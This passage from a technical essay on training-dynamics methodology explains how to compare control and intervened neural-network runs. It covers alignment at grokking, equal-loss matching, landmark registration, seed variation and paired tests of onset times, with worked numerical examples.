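where g is the epoch at which the run groks. Every run starts at t = −1 and groks at t = 0. Without this alignment, the networks in the study would be hard to compare, because g ranges from 29 to 3,000 depending on their size. At epoch 500, some had generalized long before and others were nowhere near it.

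Aligning runs by their transitions helps show what happens before and after. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracks a measure of curvature in the loss landscape that rises before networks generalize. In one run on subtraction modulo 97, it rose at step 2,000 and the network grokked at step 3,600. In a run from a much slower regime, it rose at about step 185,000 and the network grokked at about step 585,000. The curvature therefore rose 1,600 steps before grokking in the first run and about 400,000 steps before it in the second, but these lead times are much closer as shares of the total time to grokking, at 44% and 68%.

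An aligned plot cannot show whether an intervention moved the transition, because alignment sets every onset to zero. If an intervention delays everything by 10,000 steps, the aligned curves can still match perfectly from the moment learning begins. Dividing by g, as the formula above does, also removes any change in overall speed. Researchers have to measure any shift before they align the runs.

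Aligning runs at the transition also excludes every run that never had one. In the curvature study, control runs that never generalized still showed a 30- to 50-fold rise in the measure. A plot aligned at grokking would omit these runs and make the rise look like a more reliable warning sign than it is.

The alignment can even create a small jump. In the earlier example, noisy accuracy has levelled off at 93%. If researchers align the runs at their first crossing of 95%, the average curve is at least 95% at the alignment point, because every run is, and falls back to about 93% immediately afterwards. Aligning on a sustained crossing or a smooth fit reduces this problem.

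### Equal distance from grokking, unequal maturity

It is tempting to treat runs at the same distance from their transitions as equally developed. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested this assumption for the embedding, the matrix that turns each input number into a vector. The measure was effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the matrix spreads its variance:

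effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k.

Truong trained small networks without attention on modular arithmetic, with six seeds per setting. In each setting, the overall size of the weights stayed at a fixed multiple of the size that unconstrained networks reach when they grok. Grokking meant that median test accuracy had reached 90%, and training continued to step 200,000. Two neighbouring settings for addition modulo 59 looked almost the same at grokking:

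| Size of weights | Effective rank at grokking | Effective rank after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 46 | about 42 |
| 1.05 | about 48 | about 12 |

A researcher who compared the settings only at grokking would see a difference of about 4% and miss that one embedding's rank later fell to a quarter of its value while the other's hardly changed. The first setting is unusual because its accuracy levelled off near 99%, but the problem also appears in the settings that generalized fully, where the rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value.

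On addition, the embedding came close to its final rank a median of 18,000 steps after grokking, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The exact lag depends on the threshold for "close". In transformers the effect was smaller, with ranks at grokking about 1.3 to 1.5 times their final values, but the lag was still about 27,000 steps.

For intervention studies, Truong's most useful experiment is one that changes the architecture. Truong calculated how much of the embedding's total compression was complete at grokking:

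(rank at initialization − rank at grokking) / (rank at initialization − final rank)

In a transformer without LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal activity, this share was 0.87. Adding only LayerNorm lowered it to 0.25. At zero distance from grokking, one architecture had almost finished compressing its embedding and the other had barely started. Someone who compared them at that point could easily mistake an embedding that compresses later for one that stays more complex. The experiment used few seeds, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

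Other internal measures can change before grokking. Truong cites a study in which a measure of how well the parts of a Fourier circuit work together reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. A network can therefore look mature by one measure while still looking immature by another.

Waiting longer helps but doesn't guarantee that a measure has settled. In some of Truong's networks with weak weight decay, the effective rank was about 22 at grokking, stayed level for a while, and fell to about 4 much later. Truong therefore recommends checking that the supposed final value has stopped changing.

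### Equal age, unequal distance

The alternative is to compare runs after the same amount of training. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) compares two versions of a one-layer transformer this way, both of which learned addition modulo 113. The control is a standard network with weight decay. The other, Sphere+Fourier, has no weight decay, rescales its internal vectors to length one after each operation, and starts with waves of selected frequencies in its embedding.

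For this comparison, Hampton and colleagues trained all 20 runs, ten per version, for 50,000 epochs and saved checkpoints at the same epochs. Each epoch was one update on the full training set, so the two versions were also matched in updates and data. In many of their other experiments, they stopped a run once it had generalized, so a network that generalized quickly would have had much less training by its last checkpoint than a slow one.

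They measured the effective dimensionality of the embedding, which is Truong's formula applied after subtracting the average embedding vector. Both versions started near 72 and were still similar at epoch 1,000. By epoch 50,000 they were far apart:

| At epoch 50,000 | Control | Sphere+Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 22.9 | 80.2 |
| Directions that explain 90% of variance | 19.1 | 69.1 |
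| Mean test accuracy | 37.5% | 100% |

The gap in effective dimensionality is large compared with the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 6.1 and 0.4). Both versions had trained for equally long, so the gap cannot come from a difference in training time. But they were at different stages of learning, since all ten Sphere+Fourier runs had generalized and only two of the ten control runs had. The control averages therefore mostly describe networks that had not yet generalized, while the Sphere+Fourier averages describe networks that had generalized long before.

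Hampton and colleagues call this difference in outcomes a confound. They also note that the two versions differ in initialization, the rescaling of internal vectors, the output layer, the scale of its outputs and weight decay, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Weight decay alone might explain much of the gap, because it shrinks weights that the task does not maintain, and only the control had it. They therefore treat the measurements as descriptive and do not claim that effective dimensionality caused or prevented grokking.

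The results still show that, at least in these networks, compressing the embedding was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. Sphere+Fourier reached 100% accuracy with an effective dimensionality of 80, while the control embeddings compressed heavily and most of those networks failed the test.

If an intervention moves the transition, no pair of checkpoints can match in both age and distance, because

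age = onset time + distance from the transition

Suppose the control run groks at step 5,000 and the intervened run at step 15,000. If researchers compare each run 10,000 steps after it groks, the control run is at step 15,000 and the intervened run is at step 25,000, with 10,000 more steps of weight decay. If they compare both at step 25,000 instead, the control run has had twice as long to change after grokking. They could also match the runs by loss, but the runs would still differ in total steps, steps since grokking, or both.

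It is usually best to continue both runs until the measure levels off, then plot it over the whole of each run and mark the transitions. If the curves level off at different values, the intervention changed the final result of training, and it no longer matters whether the runs are compared at equal age or at equal distance from the transition. If they level off at the same value, any gap at earlier checkpoints was only a difference in timing. When a run ends before its curve is flat, researchers can report both comparisons and should be cautious about any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

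## Comparing runs at equal loss

An intervention that delays a transition may have acted on that transition in particular, or it may have slowed all learning. For example, halving the learning rate would probably make induction heads form later, but it would delay almost everything else too, so we would learn little about induction from the result. A loss-matched comparison tries to separate these possibilities by comparing runs at checkpoints with equal loss instead of equal step, using loss as a measure of overall progress. If induction heads form later in the intervened run but at the same loss, a general slowdown is enough to explain the delay.

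The loss at onset is also the same whether researchers count training in steps or in tokens. This helps when the two units lead to opposite conclusions, as they do when Aoyama and colleagues vary the batch size.

### Matching step by step

1. Choose a reference loss and compute it in the same way for both runs, preferably on a fixed held-out text.
2. Smooth the two loss curves, L₀(t) for the control run and L₁(t) for the intervened run.
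3. Date the transition in each run with the same onset rule, which gives T₀ and T₁.
4. Read off the loss at onset in each run, L₀(T₀) and L₁(T₁), and compare them.
5. To express the gap in steps, find M, the step at which the intervened run first reaches the loss L₀(T₀).

The delay then splits into two parts:

T₁ − T₀ = (M − T₀) + (T₁ − M)

The first bracket is the delay that the slower loss curve predicts. The second is the remainder, which pace does not explain.

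Smoothing can bias this comparison because a trailing average lags behind a falling loss. Suppose the control loss is 2 + 60/√t, and the intervened run takes 1.3 times as many steps to reach each loss. The control run makes its transition at step 2,000 and the intervened run at step 2,600, both at a loss of 3.34. Averaging over the previous 500 steps would give losses of 3.44 and 3.41, because the average lags more on the steeper curve. At equal smoothed loss, the transitions would then seem to be almost 100 steps apart. Averaging over a window centered on each step nearly removes this error.

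Steps 1, 2 and 5 are enough to measure pace alone. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 290-million-parameter language model and, from training step 1,000, kept shifting its data toward the examples they expected it to learn from most. They compared how long this run and its control took from that step to reach the same validation loss, and found a speed-up of about 1.12.

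### How much of a delay is pace?

With the same two loss curves, the intervened run reaches the control's onset loss of 3.34 at step 2,600, so pace alone predicts a delay of 600 steps. What remains depends on when the transition actually happens:

| Onset in intervened run | Loss at onset | Total delay | Predicted by pace | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 3.46 | 200 | 600 | −400 |
| 2,600 | 3.34 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
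| 3,900 | 3.10 | 1,900 | 600 | 1,300 |

In the last row, the general slowdown leaves 1,300 of the 1,900 steps unexplained. The sign changes in the first row, where the transition came 200 steps later than in the control run but 400 steps earlier than expected from the general slowdown. The intervention therefore delayed this transition less than it delayed the rest of learning.

The remaining 1,300 steps are steps of the slower run. The control run reaches a loss of 3.10 at step 3,000, so in its own steps the transition was only 1,000 steps late. Counting this way splits the 1,900-step delay into 1,000 steps for the transition and 900 for pace, instead of 1,300 and 600. Ratios avoid this ambiguity. The onset came 1.95 times as late, which is 1.3 for pace times 1.5 for the transition itself.

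### Transitions that occur at the same loss

Most of the evidence for the method comes from models of different sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed language models with up to 175 billion parameters and found that the same behaviours mostly emerged at a similar perplexity (the exponential of the loss).

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted performance against training loss, the points for all three sizes fell on one curve for each task. On four harder tasks, including exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model performed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

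Du and colleagues found one exception in published curves for the LLaMA models. Early in training, at losses above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that the published curves had been smoothed exponentially, which would distort the earliest points most, but they did not have the checkpoints to test this.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on abrupt transitions within training. Its small transformers read several number sequences, each with its own hidden rule, cut into segments and interleaved. A label before each segment identifies its sequence. When a label returns, the model must use it to recall the right sequence and predict the first value after the label. To predict the second value, it can also use the first as a clue, and it learns this easier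 skill earlier.

Larger models made these transitions after fewer training examples, but all four model sizes made them at similar held-out losses (here a squared error). The easier skill began to appear at a loss slightly above 0.1 in all four, and recall from the label at about 0.065. In another plot of label recall, the smallest model made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a sizeable gap on this scale.

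Induction heads fit the pattern less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined, despite the models' different sizes. Larger models usually have a lower loss at the same step, so equal steps probably align this transition better than equal loss does. The study used only eight checkpoints per model, too few to rule out moderate differences in onset, but Olsson and colleagues also found the transition in the same window of tokens across model sizes. Whether a transition follows the loss should therefore be tested for each transition, ideally with control runs that differ only in a setting known to change the pace of training.

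### The transition lowers the loss

Matching runs by loss can be circular, because a skill that improves predictions also lowers the loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an extreme case, a small transformer in which the emergence of the induction head drives the drop in training loss. Matching two such runs by loss largely matches them by the transition itself, which would hide a real delay.

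An equal-loss comparison can mislead even if it is only partly circular. Suppose both runs have the same background loss of 2 + 60/√t, and the transition lowers it by 0.2 nats. The transition happens at step 2,000 in the control run and at step 3,000 in the intervened run. The intervention has not changed the pace of anything else, so the whole 1,000-step delay is specific to the transition.

| Point at which the control loss is read | Control loss | Intervened run reaches it at | Delay attributed to pace |
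|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the drop | 3.34 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Halfway through the drop | 3.24 | about 2,340 | about 340 |
| Just after the drop | 3.14 | about 2,760 | about 760 |

An onset rule with a high threshold dates the transition near the end of the drop, so it would hide most of the specific delay.

The problem also affects the evidence for matching runs by loss. Daniels and colleagues measured held-out loss on sequences that require recall. By a rough calculation from their settings, about 2% of positions depend on recalling a sequence from its label. The squared error at those positions falls from about 1 to about 0.015, so this skill alone should lower the average loss by roughly 0.02. Some of the agreement between model sizes at a loss of 0.065 may therefore arise because the loss itself includes recall error.

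The remedy is a reference loss that excludes the skill. For induction, one candidate is the loss at the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss hardly improves beyond that position before the transition but does afterwards, so most of the benefit of induction comes at later tokens. The loss at token 50 also keeps falling during training, so it can be used to track general progress.

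A stricter reference would score only positions where the current token has not occurred before in the context, since an induction head then has no earlier occurrence to find. Leaving out only the tokens that a head could copy correctly would keep the positions where induction makes predictions worse, such as "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice. Researchers can check the reference by disabling the induction heads in a finished control network. If the reference loss rises noticeably, either it still includes induction or the heads also do something else that affects it.

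### Slower learning or a higher loss?

An intervention can affect even a reference loss that excludes the skill. Comparing runs at equal loss can therefore bias the estimated effect, as can comparing groups at equal values of any variable that the treatment changed. Suppose an intervention helps a model predict punctuation, which lowers its loss by 0.2 nats at every step, and has no other effect. The transition happens at step 2,000 in both runs, but the run with the intervention reaches the control's onset loss of 3.34 at about step 1,515. The decomposition then wrongly attributes to the intervention a 485-step speedup in learning and a 485-step delay in the transition.

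We cannot tell from the loss curve which description is right. In the first worked example, slowing the curve by a factor of 1.3 turns 2 + 60/√t into 2 + 68.4/√t. Raising the part of the loss above 2 by 14% at every step gives the same formula. A run that learns more slowly would therefore have the same loss curve as a run that learns at the normal pace but predicts everything a little worse.

This problem also arises in curve registration, where statisticians align curves that pass through similar stages at different times. They distinguish phase variation, a difference in timing, from amplitude variation, a difference in height. According to *Review of Clustering Methods for Functional Data* (2022), phase variation cannot be identified when curves vary in both timing and height, and separating the two depends heavily on prior knowledge of how each arises.

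One standard solution is to align the curves by landmarks, which *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) describes as a traditional method. *Bayesian registration of functions and curves* (2013) gives the example of children's growth curves. Children reach puberty at different ages, so it makes sense to align their curves by developmental stages like this before comparing heights and growth rates. *Functional Modeling of Learning and Memory Dynamics in Cognitive Disorders* (2025) aligns the learning curves of mice to separate how well each animal performs from how quickly it improves.

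For training runs, a landmark is an earlier event that does not depend on the transition under study. If it occurs at step G₀ in the control run and G₁ in the intervened run, pace alone predicts that the transition will come at

T₀ · G₁ / G₀

If the landmarks are at steps 500 and 650, the predicted step is 2,600, as in the first worked example. In the punctuation example, the landmark would be at step 500 in both runs, so the false delay would disappear.

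*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports phases that could provide landmarks. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, language models passed through phases in which their predictions followed the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. A researcher could use the step at which predictions most closely match the frequencies of word pairs as the landmark. The phases appeared in three architectures and at sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, so an intervened run has a fair chance of showing them too.

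The previous-token head is a worse alignment point because induction heads rely on it. An intervention may delay induction by delaying this head, and aligning the runs at its formation would then remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

A landmark also predicts the onset correctly only if the pace factor stays constant. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that it may not. On a synthetic task, they resumed training from three checkpoints and each time moved 10 percentage points of sampling probability to examples the model was about to learn. The run reached a target loss 2.32 times as fast from step 100,000, 3.42 times from step 200,000 and 5.58 times from step 300,000. Landmarks on both sides of the transition would reveal such a drift.

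There are settings in which one rescaling works for the whole run. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) normalizes each loss curve as

ℓ(x) = (L(x · t_end) − L_∞) / (L(t_end) − L_∞)

where x is the share of the training compute used so far, t_end is the end of the run and L_∞ is the loss that no amount of training would remove. When each model size had the amount of training that used its compute best, the normalized curves were nearly identical. *Abra* (2026) found the same for models that generate images.

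An intervention can easily stop normalized loss curves from collapsing onto one another. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the curves of large language models coincide only if the runs have the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter and AdamW timescale (roughly, how long an update continues to affect the weights). Changing the weight decay alters that timescale, so a single pace factor may not describe the effect. Even a perfect collapse would not separate slower learning from a higher loss, as in the worked example, where both runs have the normalized curve 1/√x.

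### Equal loss, different skills

Two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. Wang, Yang and colleagues fitted S-curves to the loss on individual tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found that the smooth overall loss curve is largely a sum of many small transitions that happen at different times. An intervention that makes the model learn some tokens earlier and others later can therefore leave the average loss unchanged.

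Several studies have found that models with the same loss can differ in downstream performance. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of models with equal pretraining loss. Larger models did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three synthetic datasets. Performance also depended on the training algorithm and on the number of extra steps after the loss had levelled off. Du and colleagues replied that the theory behind these results applies only near the lowest possible loss, which large language models rarely approach, and that their own tests used prompts without further training.

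More recent results are harder to dismiss this way. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay. In three of its five groups, some models had similar pretraining loss but different downstream performance. All three groups had only 20 training tokens per parameter. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a wide network with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256 on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

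Optimizers may differ in what they learn first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that AdEMAMix concentrated on frequent skills more than Adam did, while Lion tended to learn a skill completely or not at all. The paper did not compare the optimizers at equal loss, so this only suggests that runs with different optimizers could reach the same loss having learned different skills.

A model can even get worse at a skill while its loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

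These studies undermine the assumption that equal loss means equal progress, but none of them compares onset times, so they do not show how inaccurate a loss-matched onset would be. There is also evidence that supports the method for comparing architectures. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which have a different design, and found that models with similar loss on the same pretraining data also had similar loss on many test tasks.

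To check whether runs with equal loss have different skills, researchers can record the loss on many separate tokens. Olsson and colleagues did this for 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, which gives every checkpoint a list of 10,000 losses. Researchers can then look for the control checkpoint whose list is most similar to the intervened run's list at onset. If even the best match is poor, the control run never passed through an equivalent stage, and matching the onset to any single control step is not meaningful.

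Runs can also be compared by the order in which they learn things. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained two models on different mixtures of the same synthetic data. Because the mixture can change the pace of learning, they counted, for each example, how many others each model had learned first. Across 5,955 examples, the two models' counts had a correlation of 0.87. In an intervention study, one could measure the share of other tokens the model learns before the transition. A slowdown that affects all learning equally leaves this share unchanged, even if the pace varies during training. If the share rises from 30% to 60%, the transition has come later relative to the rest of learning. Small changes in order mean little, because the positions of individual examples differed between the two models, especially for examples learned late.

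### Different data and objectives

Losses are comparable only if they measure the same thing. When Wang, Yang and colleagues gave more weight to texts that a model was about to learn, the training loss fell faster but approached a higher minimum, because those texts were harder to predict. They had to use a common validation set to show that learning had sped up by 11%. Changing the objective, as HAPAX does, causes the same problem.

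Loss per token can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, even on the same text. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and its tokens average 4 characters, while another has a loss of 3.5 and its tokens average 5. Per character, the losses are 0.75 and 0.70, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts the text better. Du and colleagues suggest comparing such models on a public validation set, using a perplexity that accounts for vocabulary size.

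Measuring both runs' loss on the same text makes the numbers comparable, but the choice of text may still favour one run. *LLMs on the Line* found that the pretraining data largely determines how loss on one dataset relates to loss on another. If an intervention replaces some web text with computer code, the intervened model will look less advanced on web text and more advanced on code. Matching on each text separately gives two estimates of the remainder. If they have the same sign, the conclusion that the transition was early or late for its stage does not depend on which of the two texts is used. If the signs differ, loss matching cannot show whether it was early or late.

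### Grokking, plateaus and rising loss

Comparing runs at equal loss does not work for grokking. The network fits its training data early, so training loss is near zero throughout the delay before it generalizes and hardly distinguishes one stage from another. Held-out loss can't be used instead, because its drop is the transition being measured.

A separate landmark works better here, such as the step at which the network fits its training data or, for modular addition, the step at which excluded loss starts to rise. If an intervention doubles the time to each of these landmarks and to generalization, it plausibly slowed training as a whole. If it delays only generalization, the delay arose after the landmarks.

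Loss matching may still be possible when a language model groks one skill during pretraining. Du and colleagues point out that a model can fit some patterns, such as addition, while it still underfits its data as a whole. The total loss then keeps falling before the model generalizes on addition, even if the loss on additions in the training data is flat.

A slowly falling loss makes matching imprecise for ordinary runs too. If the control loss at step t is 2 + 60/√t, an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 30 steps at step 2,000, but about 940 at step 20,000. Researchers should convert the uncertainty of the loss into steps, and avoid matching where that uncertainty is as large as the delay they want to explain.

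The loss may also rise during training, so one value could correspond to two stages. In the experiments of Daniels and colleagues, held-out loss rose late in training as the models overfitted, most clearly in the larger ones. Using the first crossing of the reference loss gives a unique match, but it does not help if the transition happens during the rise. Matching is safest where both smoothed curves are falling. Outside that range, the runs have to be aligned by a landmark instead.

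### Reading steps and loss together

Reporting both alignments costs almost nothing once the curves exist, and the combination is more informative than either alone. The columns of this table give the intervened run's loss at onset relative to the control's:

| Onset in steps | Lower loss | Equal loss | Higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Transition held back relative to other learning | All learning slowed about equally | Other learning slowed more than the transition |
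| Unchanged | Other learning sped up, transition did not | No effect on either | Other learning slowed, transition did not |
| Earlier | Other learning sped up more than the transition | All learning sped up about equally | Transition brought forward relative to other learning |

These readings assume that the reference loss excludes the skill and is comparable between the runs. If the reference loss includes the skill, the "equal loss" column is the least trustworthy, because a delay specific to the transition can be wrongly placed there. Treating two losses as equal also requires evidence that any difference between them is small relative to the delay; failing to detect a difference is not enough. In the worked example, a gap of 0.05 nats near step 2,000 would correspond to about 150 steps, which is negligible for a delay of 2,000 steps but not for one of 200.

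The "lower loss" and "higher loss" columns are ambiguous because an intervention can change the loss for reasons unrelated to the pace of learning, as in the punctuation example. Checking a landmark can often resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the transition comes 1,000 steps later and at a lower loss. If earlier landmarks have not moved, the intervention probably delayed the transition itself, and the full 1,000 steps are the better estimate of that specific effect. If the landmarks also came proportionally later, the intervention probably slowed learning in general and lowered the loss in some other way.

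## Variation across seeds and how to test a difference in onset

Onset time varies between seeds, so each run gives one draw from a distribution of onset times. The sample size in an intervention study is therefore the number of runs, however many checkpoints each run has.

Treating checkpoints as independent observations can make chance variation look like an effect. Suppose two runs with identical settings follow logistic curves of width 200, and their midpoints are at steps 5,000 and 7,000 only because their seeds differ. A paired t-test comparing their accuracy at 100 checkpoints over 10,000 steps gives t ≈ 5.7. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect, is about 10⁻⁷. This is good evidence that these two curves differ, but it is no evidence that another pair of runs would differ in the same direction. Adding test questions or evaluating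 more often measures T more precisely for a given run, but doesn't increase the number of runs.

### Where the variation comes from

A seed in a grokking experiment can control the initial weights, the order of the data and the split of the examples into training and held-out sets. The hardware, the software and the number of processor threads also affect training, because they change how the computer rounds its results, and usually no seed controls them.

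Studies differ in what their seeds change. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained ten language models at each of five sizes, with seeds that changed both the initial weights and the batches. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reran grokking experiments with new initial weights but used the full training set at every step, so data order could not contribute to the variation. Researchers who borrow an estimate of seed variation from another study should check what its seeds controlled.

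Researchers can separate two sources by crossing them, which means training every combination of several weight seeds i and several data-order seeds j:

T_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here a_i is the effect of the initial weights, b_j is the effect of the data order, and e_ij is whatever they do not explain separately. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used this design to study final performance on language tasks and found that some seeds for the initial weights, and some for the data order, did better than others.

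The evidence from pretraining is weaker. The PolyPythia collection includes 160-million-parameter models labeled as varying only the initial weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared these models and suggested that data order may matter somewhat more for how much different kinds of text contribute to training. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the models labeled as having different initial weights share both their initial weights and their data order with the original Pythia model. They still ended up as far from it as models trained on reordered data. The comparison therefore can't show what initial weights contribute, and much of the variation seems to remain even when initial weights and data order are both fixed.

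Very small disturbances can be enough to make trained models differ. In one experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), runs differed only in one randomly chosen weight, which was changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The trained models varied about as much as they did with other sources of randomness.

The timing of the broad stages of training can be quite regular across seeds for one model and vary widely for another. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into five states. In the 160-million-parameter models, the transitions between states came at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with spreads across seeds of 0, 800, 1,500 and 1,600 steps. (The zero partly reflects checkpoints that were 1,000 steps apart.) At 410 million parameters, the first transition came at a mean of step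 18,000, and the spread of 22,600 steps was larger than that mean, even after they excluded two runs with spikes in their loss.

### The same seed in a different numerical environment

Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested whether this affects grokking in an 11,856-parameter transformer trained on addition modulo 10. A run counted as grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. The seed fixed the data split and the batch order, and every run started from the same pretrained weights.

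Ootani trained a network from each of 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four, which changes only the order of the additions. Similar numbers of runs grokked, 74 with one thread and 81 with four. But the outcome differed for 49 seeds, about a sixth, with 28 grokking only with four threads and 21 only with one. For one seed, the best accuracy was 80% with one thread and 0% with four. In a separate comparison with stronger weight decay, 19 of 100 seeds had different outcomes on a CPU and a GPU, although 86 runs grokked on one and 85 on the other.

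Ootani tested the totals with McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds whose outcome changed. If the thread count has no overall effect, each of these seeds is equally likely to have changed in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 then has a probability of 0.39. The 95% interval for the difference in grokking rates runs from 2.2 percentage points higher with one thread to 6.9 points higher with four, so a large overall effect is unlikely.

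The paired comparisons did not confirm two large effects suggested by earlier observations, in which changing the thread count seemed to lower the grokking rate from 95% to 55% and using a GPU seemed to lower it from 95% to 45%. Ootani also describes a third mistake, concluding that the network couldn't learn (a·b + c·d) mod 10, as a seed confound, but the evidence doesn't fit that description. The network failed with all ten seeds and succeeded when Ootani changed the settings, for example by providing more training data. Running more seeds reduces the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, but it doesn't show whether a result holds under other settings.

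As the accuracy threshold varies between 60% and 80%, the number of changed outcomes ranges from 45 to 62 of 300 in the thread comparison and from 8 to 23 of 100 in the CPU–GPU comparison. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are equally sensitive.

### When runs fall into two groups

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models differing only in their seeds often had bimodal final performance, meaning that they formed two groups rather than a single cluster around the mean. One task was to turn statements into questions, and the test sentences showed whether a model had learned the grammatical rule or a shortcut. The 80 runs with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most runs with six layers reached 100% and some scored 0%, so their mean accuracy does not describe a typical run.

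Thresholds in the metric do not explain these groups. Zhao and colleagues also reinitialized the final attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 80 different seeds and continued training. A continuous measure of loss on multiple-choice questions was still bimodal. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far data are from the closest distribution with one peak, rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had one peak, so the split was not visible in it.

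These results concern final performance, but onset times also vary widely. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated when Pythia models first completed a repeated string correctly, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. The onset differed considerably between seeds of the same size. All ten seeds learned the task at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Because the test used one string, and onset varies somewhat between strings, part of the spread may be specific to that string.

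An intervention can change how many runs fall into the early and late groups without moving either group. Suppose 60% of control runs make the transition near step 5,000 and 40% near step 15,000, and an intervention changes these shares to 80% and 20%. The mean onset falls from 9,000 to 7,000 steps, although no run has an onset near either number. The median stays near 5,000. "The intervention made early transitions more common" describes the change better than "the transition came 2,000 steps earlier".

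With five runs per condition, the control group in this example has a 14% chance of containing more early runs than the intervened group, which would make the intervention look harmful. Researchers should therefore plot the onset of every run and, if the onsets clearly form two clusters, report the share of runs in each and the timing within each. Runs that never make the transition need to be handled separately.

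### What pairing can gain

Researchers often use the same seeds for the control and intervened runs, then analyse the difference D = T₁ − T₀ for each seed. If s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the two onset times and r is their correlation across seeds, then

Var(D) = s₁² + s₀² − 2 r s₁ s₀

If the standard deviations are equal, the variance of the paired difference becomes 2s²(1 − r). Pairing then multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.9 would cut it by 90% and a correlation of zero would leave it unchanged.

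This correlation can weaken even when the intended computation stays the same. In Ootani's counts, with grokking coded as 1 and failure as 0, the outcomes of the same seed have a correlation of about 0.58 between one thread and four, but only 0.23 between CPU and GPU. Outcomes differed between CPU and GPU for 19 of the 100 seeds, and unrelated outcomes would have differed for about 25, which is not much more. These correlations are for success or failure, and those for onset times could be different. A real intervention changes the intended computation, so it might well produce weaker correlations.

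Chaotic dynamics limit the benefit of pairing because small differences early in training can grow until two runs have little in common. A researcher can estimate how serious this is by training the control twice with the same seeds on different hardware. If the onset times in the two sets are only weakly correlated, pairing control and intervention runs by seed will probably not help much.

Pairing also helps little when the intervention changes the architecture. A wider network has more weights to initialize, and Zhao and colleagues note that initializations from the same seed have no meaningful relation between models of different sizes. The two runs can still share their data order, but this helps only if data order causes much of the variation.

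Pairing runs may reduce the variance of the difference in onset only modestly, even when their onsets are highly correlated, if the intervention also makes onset much less variable. With standard deviations s₀ = 1,000 and s₁ = 200 and correlation r = 0.9, the variance of the difference is 680,000, only 35% below the 1,040,000 for unrelated runs.

Pairing is still worthwhile when it takes no extra effort, since it ensures both conditions use the same data splits. The statistical test should then use the paired differences. A test that treats positively correlated runs as independent overstates the uncertainty and may miss a real effect.

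### Differences or ratios?

The usual difference, T₁ − T₀, is natural if an intervention adds a fixed number of steps, such as a warm-up period during which the network learns nothing. Many interventions instead change the speed of training, which multiplies the onset time. For these, researchers can analyse the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(T₁ / T₀) = ln T₁ − ln T₀

Averaging these values and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the ratios. This invented example has three seeds:

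| Seed | Control run | Intervened run | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 780 | −220 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,600 | −400 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 8,200 | −1,800 | 0.82 |

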